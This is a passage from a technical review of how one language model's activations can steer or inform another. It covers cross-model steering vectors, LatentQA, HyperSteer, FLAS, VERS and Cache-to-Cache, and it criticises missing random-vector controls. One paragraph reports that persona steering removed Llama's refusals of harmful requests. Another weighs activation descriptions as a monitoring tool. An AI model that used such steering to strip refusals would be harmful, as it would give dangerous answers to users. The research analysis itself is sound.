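The three receivers are instruction-tuned, and the tests cover 15 benchmarks. These are the average scores by subject. "Own vector" means that the receiver supplied the vector itself, which the team tested in two subjects:

| Subject and sender | Receiver | Alone | Own vector | Sender's vector | Sender alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, from a medical Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 53.6 | 57.0 | 76.6 |
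| | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 31.2 | 31.2 | 32.2 | 76.6 |
| Language understanding, from Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 82.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.5 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 46.7 | 47.0 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Finance, from a financial Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | – | 51.5 | 60.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5 | – | 70.9 | 60.0 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 37.2 | – | 39.5 | 60.0 |
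| Mathematics, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4 | – | 54.9 | 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | – | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 37.9 | – | 39.3 | 58.6 |

The sender's vector raised every average and beat the receiver's own vector in five of six comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on language understanding, where its own vector raised the average by six points and the 14B model's vector raised it by five. On two safety benchmarks, a mean difference computed in Qwen2.5-7B also did better than the 14B model's vector, averaging 82.4 against 79.2.

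The gains probably did not come from the experts' knowledge. Only three of the twelve combinations have equal widths, and in all three the models come from the same family. In the other nine, there was no reason to expect the encoder to point the vector in a meaningful direction in the receiver. Yet Qwen gained 4.4 points in medicine and 5.3 in finance from Llama experts, about as much as Llama gained from the same experts without conversion. In a test on Chinese benchmarks, a vector from a Chinese-trained Llama-3.1-8B raised the average of its close relative Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 1.4 points and that of the unrelated Qwen by 4.6. If the vectors carried expertise, the closer relative should have gained more.

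Before any steering, Qwen also outscored its finance expert on a test of sentiment in financial news, 76.2 to 64.3. Steering raised Qwen's score to 78.4. Wang and colleagues count this gain as a transfer of expertise, but a change in how Qwen approached or formatted its answers would explain it at least as well.

Some baseline scores were probably low because of how the models gave their answers, since the same models did well on other mathematics problems. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B solved 86.8 percent of the GSM8K problems but scored 25.5 percent, about the guessing rate, on the mathematics subjects of MMLU. The mathematics expert solved 91.6 percent of GSM8K and scored 25.1 percent on the same MMLU subjects. Steering raised Llama's MMLU score by 6.5 points but its GSM8K score by only 1.6.

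A vector can also act on the labels of multiple-choice answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering with five random vectors of equal length and found a large average effect with the original answer labels but none when the labels were reversed.

### Which steps matter

Replacing the recursive feature machine with a mean difference or the first principal component lowered the scores. On MedQA, Llama scored 45.6 without steering, 53.6 with the full method, and 42.6 with either replacement. The difference was smaller on other tests. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, Llama scored 74.0 without steering, 83.5 with the full method, and 83.1 with the first principal component.

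Extracting the vector from the expert's states and then converting it worked better than converting the states first. Wang and colleagues didn't test their choice of layers against alternatives such as random layer pairs or the pairs with the highest mutual information. They also didn't replace the trained encoder with a random matrix, which would have shown whether training the encoder helps the receiver.

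The most important missing control is a random vector of the same length, tuned with the same search over strengths and layers. If it also raised Qwen's medical score by four points, the expert would be unnecessary. Other experiments show that the result is hard to predict. Hsu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B toward 11 tasks with vectors that recursive feature machines had found in Qwen itself. At a fixed strength, these vectors averaged 65.1, compared with 32.0 for random directions, so the direction mattered.

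Hsu and colleagues then let the strength depend on the receiver's current state:

h_new = h + (c · h + c₀) v

The values of c and c₀ were learned at each layer from ten sample answers per task. The average rose to 86.5 with the extracted vectors and to 72.4 with random ones. Random directions with a learned strength therefore beat extracted directions with a fixed strength, and were competitive with the extracted directions on six tasks, including GSM8K and MMLU. In the runs with random directions, the useful information came from the sample answers, through the learned strengths, so a gain after steering doesn't by itself show that the direction was meaningful.

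When a map converts a vector from one model for use in another, the control vector should go through the same map. *VERS* runs this control for a direction that shortens a model's reasoning. The converted direction shortened the larger models' answers, while a random direction sent through the same maps lengthened them.

### Vectors from larger models without a stated conversion

Tandon (2025), in *Can Abstract Concepts from LLM Improve SLM Performance?*, tried a simpler version. The senders were Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, both with about 14 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. The seven receivers ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to Gemma-2-9B. For each sender layer, Tandon computed the differences between activations on contrasting prompts and used their first principal component as the steering vector. The vector from the sender's layer n went into the receiver's layer n, and surplus layers received no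 vector.

Tandon doesn't explain how vectors were matched between models of different widths. Phi-4's vectors have 5,120 entries and Qwen3-0.6B's have 1,024, so Phi-4's must have been shortened somehow. Only Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have equal widths, and Llama scored lower on all three benchmarks with Mistral's vectors.

The paper describes a consistent increase in accuracy, but its main table of 63 results has 36 increases, 24 decreases and three ties. These are the average changes over the 21 pairs of models:

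| Benchmark | Average change, points | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.03 | −1.36 | +1.67 |
| MATH | +0.33 | −0.66 | +5.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.10 | −2.22 | +3.16 |

The overall average change is +0.07 points, or slightly negative without the largest gain, which took Qwen3-0.6B from 6.1 to 11.1 percent on MATH. That gain can't be confidently attributed to steering, because scores without steering varied by even more between runs. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B scored 10.7, 19.9 and 16.7 percent on MATH in the runs for the three senders. Tandon attributes such variation mostly to using different machines.

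Tandon also compared the vectors that Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B produced for ARC-Challenge. Their correlation never exceeded a few hundredths at any pair of layers, and Tandon concludes that each architecture has its own main direction for the concept. But random vectors with 5,120 entries typically correlate at about 1/√5,120, or 0.014, and the largest of almost 2,000 such correlations would be around 0.05. As with LLaDA's refusal direction, the result would be explained if the two models used unrelated coordinates, and only a map fitted between them could show whether they share the concept.

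The lack of correlation is a bigger problem for the method itself. If the two senders' vectors are at right angles, they can't both point along the receiver's direction for the same concept, and probably neither does. If the receiver improved with both, that would be good evidence that the improvement didn't depend on that direction. Tandon could have tested this directly with random vectors, but didn't try any.

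### Searching for the best strength

Tandon tried 19 strengths from 0.01 to 1 and reports choosing the best on a validation set, separate from the test questions. Choosing on the test questions would have produced apparent gains from vectors that do nothing useful. Suppose steering changes whether the answer is right on a tenth of the questions, with gains and losses equally likely. On n questions, the standard deviation of the change in score is

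√(0.1/n)

which is 0.87 percentage points for the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. The best of 19 independent results lies on average 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strength would appear to gain 1.6 points. With 200 questions, it would appear to gain 4.1. Results at neighboring strengths resemble each other, which makes the real figures somewhat smaller.

The 24 decreases support Tandon's account, since a search on the test questions would rarely have chosen a strength that lowered the score. They also suggest that the strengths searched offered little improvement. On GSM8K, the chosen strength was below 0.1, near the bottom of the range, for 16 of the 21 pairs.

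The paper's headline figure, an improvement of 7 to 15 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, comes from a different procedure, in which the model answers each test question at all 19 strengths and its most common answer counts. This doesn't use the correct answers, but voting can raise accuracy even if the steering isn't useful. If a model gets a question right 60 percent of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a majority of 19 independent attempts is right 81 percent of the time. The paper compared the vote with a single unsteered answer. Comparing it with a vote among 19 unsteered answers, sampled with some randomness, would have shown whether the vectors added anything.

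### Bringing out an ability and supplying information

A fixed vector can raise a score considerably, but it can't contain the answer to a particular question, because the receiver gets the same numbers for every question. It can make the receiver reason longer, treat the text as medical or use the expected format, but the receiver still has to find the answer using what it already knows. To supply an answer, the sender has to read the question and send something that depends on it, as an 8B model does for a 0.5B one in Draft-KV.

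Fixed vectors can bring out abilities within a single model, as Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors did in mathematics. A prompt can sometimes do the same. In Hsu and colleagues' GSM8K task, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32 percent with a prompt that left out the task's instructions, 90 percent with one that included them, and 88 percent with steering at a learned strength. The model could already solve the problems, and both the full prompt and steering brought out that ability.

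Steering should help less when the receiving model lacks the relevant knowledge. Gemma-2-2B scored 31.2 in medicine, and the expert's vector added one point. Fine-tuning it on medical examples added 9.4 points, although some of that gain may have come from learning the format. A fixed vector is poorly suited to supplying knowledge, and the smallest of Wang and colleagues' main receivers gained least. They do report larger gains in smaller Llama models, and suggest that small models have more to gain from outside knowledge.

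In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on the limits of such steering. They paired base models with versions trained to reason step by step. For each pair, they trained 5 to 15 vectors in the base model, one for each kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. They then ran both models on the same problem. Where the models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model.

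The results depended on whether the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement or by distillation, which means imitating another model's answers. These are the GSM8K scores for two versions built on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training of the reasoning model | Base model | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Distillation | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |

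The vectors closed about 76 percent of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11 percent for distilled models, across three mathematics benchmarks and four model pairs of each kind. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills the base model already has, while distillation adds new skills that vectors in the base model can't reproduce. They acknowledge better vectors might have closed more of the gap for distilled models.

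In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, they also ran a control that the other two studies lacked, replacing the vectors with random ones of equal length and keeping everything else the same. Accuracy fell below that of the unsteered base model. Adding the vector for a randomly chosen kind of step closed only 20 to 28 percent of the gap, so the reasoning model's choice of vector mattered too. Unlike a fixed vector, that choice depends on the problem, but each choice among 15 vectors conveys less than four bits, so the base model still had to do the mathematics.

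## Models trained to read another model's activations and write to them

Venhoff and colleagues used the reasoning model's activations only to select one of up to 15 ready-made vectors. Other researchers have trained models to describe activations in words, or to compute a new vector for whatever change a user requests. These systems come closest to one model reading another and steering it toward a chosen output. In most of them, though, the reading model is a copy of the receiver or starts from some of its layers, so their activations already have the same width.

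### LatentQA: answering questions about activations

In *LATENTQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. A revised version, *LATENTQA* (2026), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The model that answers, called the decoder, is a copy of the receiver, the model it reads. In the main experiments both were Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Activations from the receiver's layer 15 enter the decoder at layer 0, where token embeddings normally go, followed by a written question. The activations already have the width the decoder needs, so no map is required to convert them. Activations from the middle of a model differ greatly from embeddings, but the decoder learns to handle them during fine-tuning.

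Training requires activations whose meaning is known. To get them, Pan and colleagues put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?" and recorded the model's activations. OpenAI's o1-preview then wrote questions and answers about how the model would behave, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The dataset has 16,732 examples, about half on goals and personas and the rest on information given in the prompt.

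If the decoder received the activations of the pirate instruction, it could learn to just copy the instruction's words. The researchers therefore often hid those activations and supplied only the activations of the question about the sky, which still contain traces of the instruction because of attention.

In one reading test, the receiver had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a particular scientist, and the decoder had to identify the scientist from the activations of the user's message. With 25 scientists to choose from, the decoder was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4. But GPT-4 read only the visible conversation, while the activations contained traces of the hidden instruction. The result shows that activations can reveal something the visible text doesn't, but it is weak evidence about which model reads better.

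Another test gave the decoder the activations for a name, such as LeBron James, and asked about a related fact, such as the person's sport. Across six kinds of fact, the decoder averaged about 70 percent accuracy, compared with 38 percent for linear probes and 32 percent for Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations into an untrained copy of the model. The decoder may have recognized the name and recalled the sport from its own memory, so the fact need not have been in the activations. A larger decoder would know more facts, so this would be a bigger concern.

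Larger versions identified the hidden personas more reliably:

| Receiver and decoder | Mixed personas, % | Scientists, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 92 |

Each set had 25 personas, so the difference between 3B and 8B is about one persona. The receiver and decoder also grew together, so the improvement could come from a better decoder or from more informative activations in the receiver. Testing whether a large model reads a small one well would require keeping the receiver fixed and enlarging only the decoder.

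### Steering with the decoder's gradient

A trained decoder can also show how to change an activation. Suppose the goal is a model that promotes vegan food. The user chooses a question, "What is the model's goal?", and the desired answer, "Promote veganism". The loss measures how unlikely the decoder is to give that answer when it reads the activation h:

L(h) = −log p(answer | h, question)

The gradient ∂L/∂h gives the effect of each entry of h on this loss. Moving h a small step in the opposite direction makes the desired answer more likely:

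h_new = h − η ∂L/∂h

Here η is the step size. If the gradient for one entry is −2 and η is 0.1, that entry rises by 0.2. Repeating the step gives an activation that the decoder describes as promoting veganism. The user states the goal in words and doesn't need the contrasting texts that a mean difference requires.

In their experiments, however, Pan and colleagues passed the gradient further back and used it to change the receiver's weights. This is fine-tuning, with the decoder providing the training signal. After that, the receiver runs on its own, with no other model writing to its activations.

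In one experiment, researchers tried to reduce social bias using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain a stereotype. An unbiased model would assign both sentences the same probability, giving a probability gap of 0 and a preference of 50 percent.

| Method | Average gap in log-likelihood | Stereotyped sentence preferred, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 64.3 |
| The instruction "Pretend you are unbiased" | 3.95 | 67.9 |
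| Steering vector trained into the weights | 4.38 | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased sentences | 4.61 | 64.5 |
| Training on preferences between sentences | 3.82 | 61.7 |
| LatentQA | 3.70 | 60.9 |

LatentQA did best on both measures, but most of the bias remained and its lead over preference training was within the margin of error. The prompt was also only one short sentence. In the 2024 version, Pan and colleagues tried to make the model continue negative text positively. On a scale from 1 to 5, LatentQA scored 2.83, hardly better than the 2.80 from a prompt and worse than the 3.19 from a steering vector trained into the weights. It did better at making positive text negative, scoring 2.41 compared with 2.69 for the prompt (lower is better).

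The effect on refusals was much larger. After the researchers steered Llama toward personas such as a rogue hacker, it gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests and to 26 of 30 harmless ones. Without steering, it gave no harmful answers. They didn't compare this with ordinary fine-tuning, which they describe as a more straightforward way to misuse a model.

### HyperSteer: turning a request into a vector

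Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained a network to produce the steering vector directly. A network whose output sets part of another network's computation is called a hypernetwork. Theirs is a copy of the receiver, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B, without some of its later layers. It works in four steps:

1. The receiver reads the user's prompt, for example "Explain how to sort lists of numbers", and the system saves its hidden states at layer 20.
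2. The hypernetwork reads a steering request, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". At each of its layers, an added attention module looks up the receiver's saved states.
3. A small network converts the hypernetwork's state for the last token of the request into a vector Δ.
4. A hook adds Δ to the receiver's layer 20 state at every token.

The hypernetwork was trained on about 16,000 requests from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and example responses that fulfilled them. It learned to produce vectors that made the frozen receiver more likely to give those responses. Unlike LatentQA's decoder, it does not have to describe what it reads.

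GPT-4o-mini then gave each steered response a score from 0 to 2 for following the user's prompt, following the steering request and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't do well by forcing the requested concept into an answer that ignores the question. In this table, "seen" requests appeared in training, although the users' prompts were new:

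| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Intervention trained for each request (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, reading only the request | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, also reading the user's prompt as text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
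| HyperSteer, also reading the receiver's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

HyperSteer did better on requests it had never seen than ReFT-r1 did on requests it had trained on. HyperSteer matched prompting on requests it had seen in training, but did much worse than prompting on unseen ones.

Reading the receiver's activations also helped the hypernetwork more than reading the same prompt as text. The activations may show how the receiver has interpreted the prompt, which would help the hypernetwork choose a suitable vector. Part of the gain could instead come from attention modules that the text version lacks. Giving the hypernetwork the activations for a different prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

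Sun and colleagues used only matching models, but the design doesn't require equal widths. The learned matrices in the attention modules could take in states of any width, and the final network could output a vector of any length, so a larger model from another family could serve as the hypernetwork. Pretraining would probably matter, since starting from random weights lowered the 2B model's score on unseen requests from 0.623 to 0.582 in a smaller test.

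HyperSteer reads the receiver's activations only once, on the user's prompt, and applies the same vector to every token. The vector can't change if the answer starts to go wrong halfway through.

### FLAS: a new change for every token

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced a method called FLAS that does respond to the current state. A small network v takes a hidden state h and a written concept c and returns a direction. FLAS moves the state a short way in that direction, computes a new direction from the result, and repeats:

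h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, t_k, c)

N is the number of steps, normally three. T sets the total strength, and t_k = kT/N tracks progress through the steps. If v always returned the same vector, the three steps would be the same as ordinary adding with strength T. Recomputing the direction at each step lets the state follow a curve, and doing this separately at each token lets the change vary through the text.

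On unseen AxBench requests, FLAS scored 1.015 with the 2B receiver and 1.113 with the 9B one, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. With one step instead of three, the 2B score fell to 0.837. Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently. Its lead is clear on the 2B model, but the 0.022 lead on the 9B model is weak evidence that it beats prompting there, because the 95 percent interval for the 2B score was about 0.046 on either side and the 9B interval is probably similar.

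FLAS reads and writes activations at every token, as a live loop requires. However, its network is a single transformer block, initialized from one of Gemma's layers, with 98 million parameters for the 2B receiver. It changes the receiver's hidden states according to a fixed concept, and there is no second language model that could judge an answer and revise the goal.

### Prompting and the side effects of steering

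AxBench checks only whether a steered response is relevant, fluent and on the requested concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. It compared 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models and averaged the damage over eleven measures. No activation steering method expressed the requested concept more strongly than the main prompting method without also doing more damage.

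That prompting method also uses one model to steer another. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger than Gemma, wrote an instruction for each concept, and Gemma received it as text before the user's question. The table shows changes in score relative to unsteered Gemma, on scales from 0 to 2, for 50 concepts in English. "Overall" is the harmonic mean from AxBench.

| Receiver | Method | Concept | Relevance to the question | Fluency | Overall |
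|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Instruction from DeepSeek | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.84 |
| 2B | HyperSteer | +0.79 | −0.34 | −0.16 | +0.58 |
| 2B | FLAS | +1.06 | −0.67 | −0.15 | +0.62 |
| 9B | Instruction from DeepSeek | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +1.03 |
| 9B | HyperSteer | +1.25 | −0.44 | −0.09 | +0.91 |
| 9B | FLAS | +1.15 | −0.41 | −0.18 | +0.85 |

On the 9B model, HyperSteer and FLAS both produced more of the requested concept than the written instruction did, but their answers lost about ten times as much relevance to the user's question as the instruction's did. Steering also carried over less well than the instruction to questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the 9B model, the written instruction kept 95 percent of its overall gain, HyperSteer 76 percent and FLAS 70 percent. With the 2B model, the figures were 100, 57 and 43 percent, respectively.

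One method, A-PSR, beat the written instruction on the overall score. It learns a direction for each concept and adjusts the direction's strength to the current activation. It gained 0.95 on the 2B model and 1.18 on the 9B model, but it worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 11 to 12 percent of their range. The weights given to those measures hardly affect the main conclusion. Yang and colleagues drew a million sets of random weights, and in more than 99.8 percent of them, no method beat the written instruction on both concept and side effects. This still held in about 90 percent of cases when a few measures received most of the weight.

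The evaluation probably understates what HyperSteer and FLAS can do. Yang and colleagues trained both on 500 concepts, whereas the original experiments used about 16,000. Jin and colleagues found that FLAS overtook prompting on the 2B model only between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. Yang and colleagues also used a four-layer hypernetwork for HyperSteer, while Sun and colleagues' best 2B version had 20 layers. More training might well raise the concept and relevance scores, but neither original paper measured the wider side effects, so it is unclear whether more training would reduce them.

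### VERS: editing a description of an activation

Ihor Vitenko's *VERS* (November 2026) puts a written description between reading an activation and writing one. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Vitenko made both from Qwen3-1.7B and trained them on activations from that model's layer 20.

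The aim was to stop the model from checking its work so often when it solves mathematics problems. Vitenko took one correct solution and found 35 places where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But". The verbalizer described the activation just before each of these paragraphs, and the last part of its description predicted what text would come next. Vitenko replaced this part with a prediction that the solution would continue, for example with "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." The reconstructor R converted both versions into vectors, and their difference gave the change:

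δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Scaling the 35 differences to length 1, averaging them and scaling the result to length 1 again gives a single direction N. As the model reasons, a hook adds this direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h_new = h + α‖h‖N

At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the hidden state itself.

Before averaging, Vitenko tested single edits at a quarter of that strength, and counted how often the next paragraph expressed doubt:

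| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph, % | Before a "Wait" paragraph, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8 | 96.5 |
| Edit predicting a check | 35.1 | 96.7 |
| Edit predicting a continuation | 6.5 | 74.2 |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5 | 94.1 |

Each edit pushed the model in the direction its words described, and the random vector didn't reproduce either effect. The averaged directions were less predictable. An average of edits that predicted "Wait, let me double-check that." did not make the model check more often over whole solutions, although subtracting N at quarter strength nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs. Vitenko also didn't test whether the reconstructor would produce a similar direction from hand-written descriptions, so it is unclear whether the verbalizer contributes anything.

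Again, a prompt is a serious competitor. The table compares N with adding "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." to the instructions for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Questions | N: tokens saved, % | N: accuracy, points | Prompt: tokens saved, % | Prompt: accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 | 45.8 | −0.8 | 34.9 | −0.1 |
| 322 harder questions from GSM8K | 51.0 | −0.2 | 32.1 | +2.6 |
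| MATH-500 | 31.3 | −3.1 | 23.9 | −1.8 |

The direction cuts more tokens, but the prompt reduces accuracy less and improves it on the harder GSM8K questions.

### Transfer from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko used ridge maps to transfer N from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger models in the same family, and tuned the strength for each. The first two results below come from 400 questions in the MATH test set, and the last comes from 128 competition problems.

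| Receiver | MATH: tokens saved, % | MATH: accuracy, points | Competition: accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2 | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1 | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The direction shortened the largest model's reasoning as much as the smallest model's, although the largest is more than 100 times larger. On the 8B and 30B models, it also saved more tokens than a mean difference computed from the receiver's own states, which saved 26.7 and 25.9 percent. The small accuracy losses on MATH are weak evidence that steering preserves accuracy, because the larger models got 98 to 99 percent of these questions right without steering. All four models lost several points on the competition problems, where checks probably catch more mistakes.

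The ability to read transferred less well. To describe an activation from a larger model, Vitenko mapped it into the 1.7B model's space and gave it to the unchanged verbalizer. The reconstructor then rebuilt it from the description, and a second map returned it to the larger model's space. This process kept 0.33 of the variance in the 8B model's activations and 0.39 in the 30B model's, compared with 0.63 when the system read the 1.7B model's activations. Vitenko didn't test reading on the 235B model.

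Most of the loss came from describing the converted states in text and rebuilding them, not from the maps, since converting the activations to the smaller model's space and back without turning them into text kept 0.58 and 0.69. Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred better than their steering vectors, but a probe only has to detect one concept, while the verbalizer has to describe the whole state.

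A further test compared the descriptions when the 1.7B model and a larger model read the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. The descriptions mostly covered the shared text and reflected this difference only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. This would be a serious weakness in a monitoring system, which has to detect what the receiver is about to do. In these tests, a small model read larger ones. A large verbalizer might do better with a small model's activations, but Vitenko didn't try that.

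Neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor runs while the receiver generates its answer. Vitenko did test a version that decided during generation when to steer. A probe read the 1.7B model's state at each paragraph break and predicted whether a useful check would come next (AUROC 0.84). If it predicted one, the hook left that paragraph break and the next three alone. This saved only 20.1 percent of tokens, compared with 29.5 percent when the hook skipped the same share of paragraph breaks at random, and it didn't improve accuracy. Reading the receiver's state fairly accurately therefore doesn't guarantee better steering.

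### The live loop so far

The closest thing to a live loop between two language models comes from Amazon Web Services. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, connected two frozen copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct that generate text side by side. The first copy gets an arithmetic problem. The second can use a calculator, but gets the problem only through the first copy's hidden states. At every token, a trained network converts the first copy's state and blends it into the second copy's state. Another small network sets the strength of the blend from the receiving copy's own state. At a later layer, the same kind of connection runs from the second copy back to the first. The connections have about 16 million parameters and learn from examples of correct calculator calls and answers. These are the percentages correct:

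| Set-up | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| First copy alone | 37.7 | 50.0 |
| Connected copies with a calculator | 95.7 | 36.2 |
| The same copies after removing the calculator | 29.2 | 27.1 |
| Two copies trained to exchange text, with a calculator | 98.4 | 46.7 |

The arithmetic result is strong evidence that specific content passes in both directions. The second copy has to get the right numbers from the first copy's states and return the result the same way. A general push toward careful answers couldn't supply the product of two three-digit numbers. The extra parameters don't explain the gain either, because bypassing the second copy while keeping the trained connections gave only 48.2 percent.

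Text still did slightly better on arithmetic, and the connection made the first copy worse at GSM8K's word problems. Flamant and colleagues suggest that the injected states disrupt reasoning the model already does well alone. They also say it is not yet known whether such a connection can pass on abilities stored in a model's weights, rather than results from a tool. A large model would need to pass on such abilities to help a small one.

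These are the parts of the loop that each system has:

| System | What reads the receiver | When it reads | What it writes | When it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | A trained copy of the receiver | While training the receiver | Changes to the weights | Before use |
| HyperSteer | A shortened, trained copy | Once, on the user's prompt | One vector per prompt and request | At every token |
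| FLAS | One small trained block | At every token | A new change each time | At every token |
| VERS | A trained copy, or a smaller model through a map | Before use | One fixed direction | At paragraph breaks |
| Bicameral Model | A second frozen copy | At every token | A new blended state each time | At every token |

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no experiment in which a larger model from another family reads a smaller model's activations and writes to them at each step. *NinaXander* (2026) is similar in that it joins frozen models from different architecture families at a middle layer. But the second model continues the first model's computation from there, and neither monitors or corrects the other.

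The existing designs could probably accommodate a larger reader. Flamant and colleagues define their converting network for models of different widths, though the copies they tested have the same width. However, a 70-billion-parameter model that processes one state for every token of an 8-billion-parameter model does about nine times as much computation as the smaller model, which is roughly what it would need to write the answer itself. HyperSteer avoids most of this computation by reading only once, and having the larger model write a prompt avoids it in the same way.

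## Cache-to-Cache and the test of sending the wrong message

In the Bicameral Model, each copy needed something that only the other had. In most other experiments, both models read the same question, so a higher score doesn't show that the receiver used the sender's message. In 2026, several teams tested two prominent methods for passing key-value caches between models by sending the receiver messages about a different question. On standard benchmarks, the wrong message usually worked about as well as the right one.

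### How Cache-to-Cache works

A key-value cache covers every token at every layer, so it contains far more than a single hidden state. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a module called a fuser to combine the caches of two models that have read the same question. For each token and layer, the fuser takes the receiver's cache entry c and the sender's matching entry s, and computes:

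c_new = c + g · F(c, s)

The fuser F is a neural network that mixes the two entries and weights the result. A learned gate g turns the fuser on or off at each layer. The receiver then answers using the new cache.

The method pairs the two models' last layers, then their second-to-last layers, and so on. To match tokens, it turns each receiver token back into text and splits that text with the sender's tokenizer. If this gives several tokens, it uses the longest.

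Both language models stay frozen. The fuser trains on 500,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a general collection of requests and answers, and learns to make the receiver predict those answers. In the main tests, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the fuser had 478 million parameters, four fifths as many as the receiver itself. These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions that each set-up answered correctly:

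| Set-up | MMLU-Redux | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 35.5 | 39.2 | 41.0 | 32.0 |
| Sender alone | 38.4 | 45.6 | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| Text from the sender | 41.0 | 44.0 | 49.5 | 35.9 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 42.9 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 41.8 |
| Cache-to-Cache, with the receiver as its own sender | 42.2 | 50.6 | 52.5 | 40.3 |
| Receiver fine-tuned without a sender | 36.8 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 35.8 |

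Across three senders, Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's average score by 9.6 to 11.9 points and beat text by 3.1 to 5.4 points. The comparison with text was not quite fair, because when sending text, the sender was instructed to give one sentence of background knowledge and not to solve the question, while the fuser had no such restriction.

The speed advantage is easier to accept. On MMLU-Redux, a question took 0.45 seconds with Cache-to-Cache and 1.60 seconds with text, mostly because the sender needed 1.3 seconds to write its message. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* that skipping the sender altogether saved hundreds of milliseconds per question when it would have sent text, and far less when it would have sent a cache.

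The original scores already gave a reason to doubt that the sender mattered much. On ARC-Challenge, the three senders scored 42.1, 33.6 and 1.5 percent alone, the last being a base model that mostly failed to follow the instructions. Paired with each of them in turn through Cache-to-Cache, the receiver scored 54.5, 53.4 and 55.4 percent. The base model may well have encoded the answers without giving them in the required form, but the small differences between the receiver's scores would also make sense if most of the gain came from the fuser.

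### System gain and pairing gain

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, tested existing methods before proposing their own. They measured the receiver's accuracy in three conditions: with the correct message (A_M), with a mismatched message (A_D) and with no message (A_R). Two differences follow:

system gain: G = A_M − A_R

pairing gain: P = A_M − A_D

Suppose a receiver correctly answers 40 of 100 questions on its own, 55 with the correct messages and 54 with messages about other questions. The system gain is 15 points, but the pairing gain is only 1. The system is useful, but 14 of those 15 points remain when the messages are about other questions.

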